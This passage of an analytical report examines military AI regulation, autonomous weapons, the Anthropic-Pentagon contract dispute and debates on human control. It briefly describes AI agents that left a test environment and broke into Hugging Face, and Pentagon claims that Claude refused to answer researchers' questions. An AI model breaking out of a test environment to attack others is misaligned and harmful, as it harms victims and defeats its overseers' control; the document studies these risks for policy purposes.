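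The expert group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The phrase is about as flexible as the Pentagon's, but the word "control" may add something. An officer can exercise judgment entirely before launch, whereas control suggests some power over the weapon afterwards. A Ukrainian pilot who loses the link after locking on has exercised judgment but has no control for the last seconds. Whether the draft would permit this presumably depends on the context, so it might allow nine seconds of uncontrolled flight over an open field but not ten minutes over a town.

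Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding one. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

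The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether to make it binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

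Diplomats blamed Russian procedural objections for the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. Some observers now say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. That would remove the veto, but the countries that make many of these weapons probably wouldn't take part. Ukraine, which relies on drones that complete attacks alone, was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

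REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, has a much wider scope than the forum that could produce binding law, which deals only with weapons that act. It covers military AI in general, including software that ranks targets or drafts orders, but its declarations are not legally binding. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes REAIM as useful for bringing policymakers and engineers together, but as less representative than the UN and less likely to produce an official agreement.

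### A supplier's own line

A contract can also restrict how a military uses AI. Anthropic loosened its usage terms for national security customers but kept a ban on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to add an "any lawful use" clause to its AI contracts.

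Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused, and Amodei argued publicly that today's AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes that designation as meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

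The Pentagon argued that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It offered evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). However, Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

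Courts have split because Hegseth made the designations under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one, because it read the second law as not requiring hostile intent. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels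 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

These rulings concern procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether a supplier should set such limits. Anthropic's term mattered because the directive permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include them. A developer also knows a good deal about where its model fails, which is a reason to let it set limits. However, an elected government, unlike a company, is accountable for how its forces fight. A customer can also avoid one supplier's limit by switching to another supplier.

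Anthropic drew its line in almost the same place as the directive. According to press reports, Maven used Claude in the Iran campaign, which began the day after the deadline. That use would be consistent with the company's terms, because the contract barred Claude from autonomous weapons but not from helping staff prepare targets at great speed.

### Guidelines for everything else

For software outside the directive, the Pentagon relies largely on six tenets of "responsible AI" from a 2021 memo, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring. For its October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office got answers from officials on ten of more than 300 projects, KJZZ reports. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Six had identified risks in using their projects in the field.

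Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but the limits on enforcement apply to all 300 projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo and not a department instruction. The office that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors' two recommendations, on staffing and on clearer responsibilities, but had acted on neither by 22 October.

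A September memo on defences against drones widens the difference in legal review between weapons and other systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, while non-weapons such as passive sensors will not face extensive review. But a sensor that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone can lead a crew to shoot the aircraft down, much as Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado did.

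The Pentagon is also organising itself around machines that act. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo sets 1 October 2027 as its start date and 7 January for naming its commander, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. She reports that the command needs authorisation from Congress. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command alone, though he may need legislation for the budget powers Hegseth wants.

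A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. That could make testing quicker and more realistic, since the people who use drones would run the trials. But it would also let a command created to get drones into use quickly decide whether they are ready. Under the current directive, a separate Pentagon testing office oversees the standards for realistic trials, and keeping that oversight would matter more if the new command tested its own systems.

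### Regulating by whether a system fires

It is fairly clear whether a rule about firing covers a given weapon, and officials can settle this before they buy it. Such a rule also puts the most scrutiny on attacks, which are usually irreversible. It leaves forces free to use thousands of ordinary programs without asking three senior officials for approval.

The rule's weakness is that adding a single button can move a system across the line. Suppose a company has a drone that can find and attack vehicles alone. If it removes the autonomous mode and adds a screen on which an operator confirms each vehicle, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and no longer needs either senior review. If the operator has five seconds to decide and confirms nearly every vehicle, the attacks will hardly change. The directive's rules on training and clear displays also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, so testers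 might notice the problem, but companies still have an incentive to add a nominal approval step.

Outsiders also can't easily check compliance. A drone's wreckage may show that it carried recognition software, but not whether a person confirmed the target. A treaty built on this distinction would depend on states keeping records of each attack and letting others examine them.

### Regulating by how much a system shapes the decision

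A rule about software's influence on decisions to attack would apply where many errors begin, such as when Lavender labels someone wrongly. The rule would still cover software that left a person to press the button, because the test would be how much people depended on its recommendation. Project Ploughshares asks whether control is meaningful when an operator approves a target chosen by a neural network whose reasoning the operator can't understand. Under a rule about firing, that approval is enough.

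The trouble is that almost everything shapes a decision. A weather forecast can rule out one of two routes, and a map can leave off a school. If the Pentagon put each of its 300 AI projects through two senior reviews of one day each, the reviews would take 600 working days, or more than two years. Many of those projects would be harmless, and some would reduce harm. Palantir's new function for flagging inconsistent intelligence strongly influences targeting decisions, and delaying it could lead to deaths.

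A program's influence also depends more on the unit using it than on the software. A program that is a minor aid when analysts spend an hour on each target in effect makes the decision when they spend 20 seconds. A review before purchase can't measure this, so regulators would need records from actual use of how long analysts spend on each target and how often they reject the program's recommendations. Armed forces rarely publish such records.

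A narrower trigger could avoid much of this difficulty. The Pentagon could extend some of the directive's existing duties to software that nominates particular people or places for attack, and to agents whose instructions other units or machines carry out without further approval. That would cover Lavender, Maven and an agent that moves the screening unit, but not the weather forecast. The duties could include realistic testing, trained users, monitoring after fielding and a display that shows the evidence behind a recommendation as well as the score. Meeting them would take time, and a commander in a hurry would be tempted to ask for a waiver.

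## Whether the power to act adds risk or moves it

A rule that applies only to machines that attack by themselves assumes that their danger comes from the power to act. Writers on military AI disagree about whether that power adds risk or moves it to an earlier decision. Davidovic argues that an agent that only advises may already have settled the outcome. Two professors at the US Army War College think that waiting for a person can do more harm than letting the machine act.

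The table compares ten cases, counting Patriot's two shootdowns separately. It leaves out Agent Network and the US Army's cyber agents because they have no public record of actions to compare. The last column is a judgement, and in Lavender's case the two sides dispute the facts behind it.

| Case | What a human check could catch | Actions per hour | Time to stop | Can somebody undo the effect? | Who made the decisive choice |
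|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | The false alarm, and it did | One report | Minutes, before any effect | Yes, until leaders retaliated | Petrov |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The misread altitude | One engagement | Nobody stopped it | No | The captain, relying on wrong reports from his crew |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Very little | One engagement | Nobody stopped it | No | The crew, relying on the software's label |
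| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | The false track, if firing had needed its own approval | One engagement | The interceptor's flight, but nobody aborted it | No | The officer who ordered launchers to ready |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Nothing after release | Unknown; about 100,000 infections in all | Expiry date in June 2012 | Infections yes, centrifuges no | Its makers, before release |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Nothing after release | Unknown; hundreds of victims | No known way to stop it | Partly, in ten days at Maersk | Its makers, before release |
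| Lavender, from 2023 | A woman's voice | Up to 180 approvals per officer | Unknown | A listing yes, a strike no | Disputed: commanders who accepted its labels, or officers judging each strike |
| Ukrainian guided drones | A wrong target, before the lock | One attack per drone | No way to stop it once the link fails | No | The pilot |
| Maven and Minab, 2026 | The outdated entry | About 42 strikes across the campaign | Nobody stopped it | The entry yes, the strike no | Staff who approved the target on old data |
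| Hugging Face, 2026 | The first step outside the test | About 320 on the first day | 58 hours for the victim, 205 for OpenAI | Passwords yes, copied data no | The agents |

In the three rows with the most deaths (the Vincennes, Lavender and Minab), the machine only advised, which shows that a person's approval is not enough to prevent disasters. These cases don't show that advice is more dangerous than action, because armed forces have mostly kept machines in an advisory role for decisions to kill people.

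### The same software with and without approval

The clearest argument that acting adds risk comes from Scharre, who imagines two reusable drones that hunt radars with the same sensor and algorithm. One radios a picture of each radar to a person and waits for approval. The other attacks whatever it finds. If the algorithm starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the person approving the first drone's attacks can stop after one bad strike. The second can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles, and it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

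The second drone can also commit its owner to a war too early. If a force sends it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, it could attack a genuine enemy radar when its commander wanted to hold fire. Better recognition software wouldn't prevent this, because the drone would have identified its target correctly.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct and the risk from an AI adviser indirect, because someone has to act on bad advice before it does harm. They add that whoever launches an autonomous weapon judges beforehand whether the attack is lawful, and that this judgement can go out of date while the weapon is searching for a target.

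A supervisor who can interrupt the machine restores only part of the protection, because people have to understand a failure before they can correct it. Scharre's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The automatic safety systems and the staff had all reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, especially when their actions are irreversible.

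The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument well, since a checkpoint at the edge of the test environment would have prevented almost all of the attack. Lavender counts against the argument because, according to the officers, the people approving strikes missed nearly every wrongly marked man. Scharre's comparison of the two drones assumes a reviewer who would notice that the algorithm had begun to fail.

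### Judgment that moves to an earlier decision

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software finds patterns and a person decides what to do. At the fourth, the machine selects and acts within a defined mission, and people exercise their authority by designing it and authorising its use. Annett and Giordano think judgment shifts into design and policy as autonomy rises, rather than disappearing. In their view, risk grows when people engage less, not simply because the machine does more.

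Kahn thinks the real danger is how people use autonomous machines and over-rely on them, and she calls it a myth that the main risk comes from making machines more autonomous. She also expects armed forces to write rules on who answers for accidents with autonomous systems, as they have for ships that run aground. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" so that commanders can stay responsible for weapons that operate far away or at another time.

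A decision made beforehand can protect people better than a rushed check. Suppose that three of the 100 trucks using a road each day carry civilians. A reviewer who has 18 seconds for each truck and catches a tenth of the mistakes would still allow an average of 2.7 attacks on civilian trucks a day. A commander who allowed attacks only at night, when civilians rarely use the road, might allow fewer than one a day without any reviewer. But the rule wouldn't protect a family that had to flee in the dark, whereas a person watching the road might recognise them.

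Moving the decision also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Annett and Giordano say authority spreads among designers, commanders and operators. Blanchard and Bruun call a similar difficulty the "many hands problem", because a weapon's behaviour reflects choices that many people made over its lifetime. In the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, other people had chosen the automatic mode that turned the officer's order into a launch.

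Stuxnet also fits the idea that judgment moves, since its makers had decided what it could damage. The Hugging Face attack counts against it, because nobody at OpenAI had decided that agents could break into another company. If the claim also covered earlier choices that allowed the attack, such as OpenAI switching off the filters, it would fit almost any accident and wouldn't help explain it, because almost every accident follows from some earlier human choice. The claim is more useful if it means that somebody considered this kind of effect beforehand and set a limit on it.

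Annett and Giordano's table also suggests that autonomy can add risk. It lists escalation and a loss of clear command only at the highest level of autonomy, where people are absent when the machine acts.

### Davidovic on what happens before approval

Braga and colleagues express the common view that AI agents in command can gather and interpret information while people keep control of the most important decisions. Davidovic argues that people can't keep meaningful control this way when LLM agents combine intelligence or manage a battle in which people may be killed. By the time a person approves a strike, the agent has made many of the judgments that determine the target.

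She distinguishes two kinds of authority. *Epistemic authority* is the right and duty to form the beliefs behind a decision, such as the belief that a truck carries weapons. *Normative authority* is the right and power to make the moral and legal choices. She argues that four features of LLM agents take both away from people.

An agent that can take the initiative decides when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. If it remembers that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it may accept a lower level of confidence or send another sensor without consulting anyone. The agent also interprets sensor data, conflicting reports and spoken orders to reconcile them, and outsiders may not be able to tell why it favoured one reading. Davidovic says that an LLM would have to interpret even a written rule about when to consult a person.

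The agent also pursues goals. It might break an order to control the air over a sector into smaller tasks, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears, deciding for itself what the order now requires. Its memory also changes how it interprets new information. It might treat a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether the agent knew something the observer didn't or had made a mistake.

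People want human judgment for safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions, and they disagree about what form it should take. Davidovic proposes a minimum that all of them could accept, which is that a person's judgment must be an important part of the explanation and justification for what happened. A force's choice of target depends mostly on the aims of the operation and the intelligence about possible targets. If an AI agent interprets both, the approving officer's judgment explains little about why the strike happened.

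She considers three objections:

- **People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent.** Davidovic accepts that people needn't decide every step. But an agent that changes its plans and learns from earlier tasks can end up so far from its designers' and commanders' intentions that those intentions no longer explain a strike. Testing may also be incomplete, since Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it.
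- **People can oversee the agent while it works.** She takes this more seriously and says that true oversight would satisfy some advocates of human judgment. But no person could follow so many steps in real time, so another AI system would have to do it, and that system would also interpret what it saw. A human supervisor would then be judging whether the agents were working properly, not whether a particular building was a headquarters.
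- **A person still makes the final decision.** She compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was seen nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She made the final decision, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the mistake. Davidovic thinks a commander who sees only what an agent has selected is in a similar position.

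Minab fits Davidovic's conclusion, because the outdated entry mattered more than the later approvals. Lavender fits too if the officers are right, though neither case shows an LLM agent choosing the evidence. But her analogy doesn't show that agents differ from human staff, who also filter what a commander sees. The captain of the Vincennes relied on his crew's mistaken reports when he fired on an airliner, killing 290 people. Davidovic could reply that human judgment does explain the outcome in that case, which means somebody can answer for it. That would help to assign responsibility, but it didn't prevent the deaths, so her argument is stronger about responsibility than about safety.

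Petrov's decision counts against her view, because he rejected the machine's report based on his own ideas about how a nuclear war would begin. He might have found the alarm harder to reject if an agent had searched other sources and found reports that seemed to support it.

Her claim that an LLM would interpret every rule is also too strong, because the rule-checking program described earlier works outside the model. She recommends some components of this kind herself, along with new testing methods and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. She considers a ban on LLM agents for this work unrealistic, and mainly wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it can't influence the result.

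Her argument covers only some military AI, and she says human control can still reduce some risks, such as those from object recognition on one-way drones. On her view, a Ukrainian pilot who chooses a truck and then loses the link may have exercised more judgment than an officer who approves an agent's target. The Pentagon's directive covers the drone but probably not the agent. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues for assessing each system separately, which would avoid grouping the drone and the agent under one label.

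### When waiting for a person does harm

Hill and Gerras argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human approval will fail in fast, intense wars. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt and start hiding the ones they miss when it speeds up. Officers who can't keep up might likewise start approving in batches, as in the sequence described for Maven, or change the system's settings without permission so that it handles more decisions automatically.

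Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person advised by an AI. They cite research in which people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm had selected them. This is weak support, since the research was about hiring and didn't compare people's decisions about using force with a machine's.

Scharre describes a stronger example of people doing worse than the machine. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched off when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots identified the problem within 11 seconds. They then made a series of errors that crashed it into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Poor displays and hard-to-understand automation contributed to their confusion, so a better handover might also have prevented the crash.

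The case for letting machines act is strongest for defending against incoming missiles and for drones that jamming has cut off from their pilots. The F/A-18 shootdown counts against it, because Patriot was responding to a missile that didn't exist, so its speed didn't help. The table includes no test of whether machines do better than tired people.

Hill and Gerras's argument also works best when the enemy sets the pace. At Minab, the United States chose when to attack.

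### Risk per action and total risk

The two sides often focus on different questions. Hill and Gerras ask whether people or machines make better decisions at high speed. Scharre is more concerned with how much damage a system, and every copy of it, could do before somebody stops it.

Suppose a brigade strikes ten targets a day with human approval and 5% of them are wrong, which is one wrong strike every two days. It then lets its drones choose targets, and they make 100 strikes a day with 2% wrong, which is two wrong strikes a day. A supporter can truthfully say that the error rate has fallen by more than half, and an opponent that the number of wrong strikes has quadrupled. As in the earlier example of a fixed target list, which figure matters depends on whether the brigade had a good reason to make the 90 extra strikes.

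AI that only advises can also raise total risk. Blanchard and Bruun warn that faster recommendations can expose civilians to more attacks in a short period, before anyone discovers that the civilians are there.

Average risk also leaves out how bad the worst day could be. If 100 drones each have an independent 1% chance of a wrong attack every day, the average is one wrong attack a day, and a day with six or more would happen about once in five years. If a shared flaw instead makes all 100 attack wrongly on 1% of days, the average is the same, but each of those days has 100 wrong attacks. Commanders and enemy governments would react very differently to these two patterns.

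### What is new when a system acts

Shared flaws existed before AI. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. An advisory system with a shared flaw can also give hundreds of officers the same bad recommendation, but some might reject it, since people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. Much of that protection disappears if the officers all trust the software, and all of it disappears if the system acts without them.

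An agent can also do something that nobody proposed. Stuxnet acted alone, but its makers had planned the sabotage. At Hugging Face, the agents came up with the attack and carried it out themselves. This risk comes from combining open-ended planning with the power to act, so a guided drone that follows the truck its pilot chose doesn't pose it.

The least tested danger is that two opposing systems could respond to each other too fast for people to intervene. If each responds within a second, they will make at least 300 moves in the five minutes an officer might need to understand what is happening. If one side takes ten minutes to approve each response, they will make only one or two moves in that time. One side can therefore slow the exchange by requiring human approval, though it may lose forces while it waits.

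Scharre's main comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes. US regulators traced it to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and to other trading programs' reactions. Researchers have disputed this account, and prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

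Stock exchanges now use "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a share's price drops too fast. They tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe and warned of a "flash war".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version of the trading halt that would automatically restrict AI systems when fighting passed a set intensity. A trading halt applies to everyone on the exchange, but in war each side would have to restrict its own systems, and an enemy who learned the threshold could cross it on purpose to weaken the other side. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* calls for a treaty to verify that humans remain on the loop, but a supervisor couldn't stop an engagement that takes milliseconds.

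None of the ten cases involves two opposing systems that both act on their own. The closest real event may have come in March 2003, the day after the Tornado was shot down, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody was killed. Both sides were American and a person decided to fire, so the incident shows only how quickly an automated signal can provoke an attack.

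There is also some evidence that using machines can calm a crisis. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems and Traditional Dynamics* describes wargames by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone tended to provoke milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. But people controlled those drones remotely, and people chose how to retaliate. Software choosing the response might not retaliate more mildly for a drone unless someone had designed it to.

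*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on an existing agreement about incidents at sea, under which states would share information about the military systems they deploy. This could help a government recognise an accident afterwards, but would not slow two systems already attacking each other.
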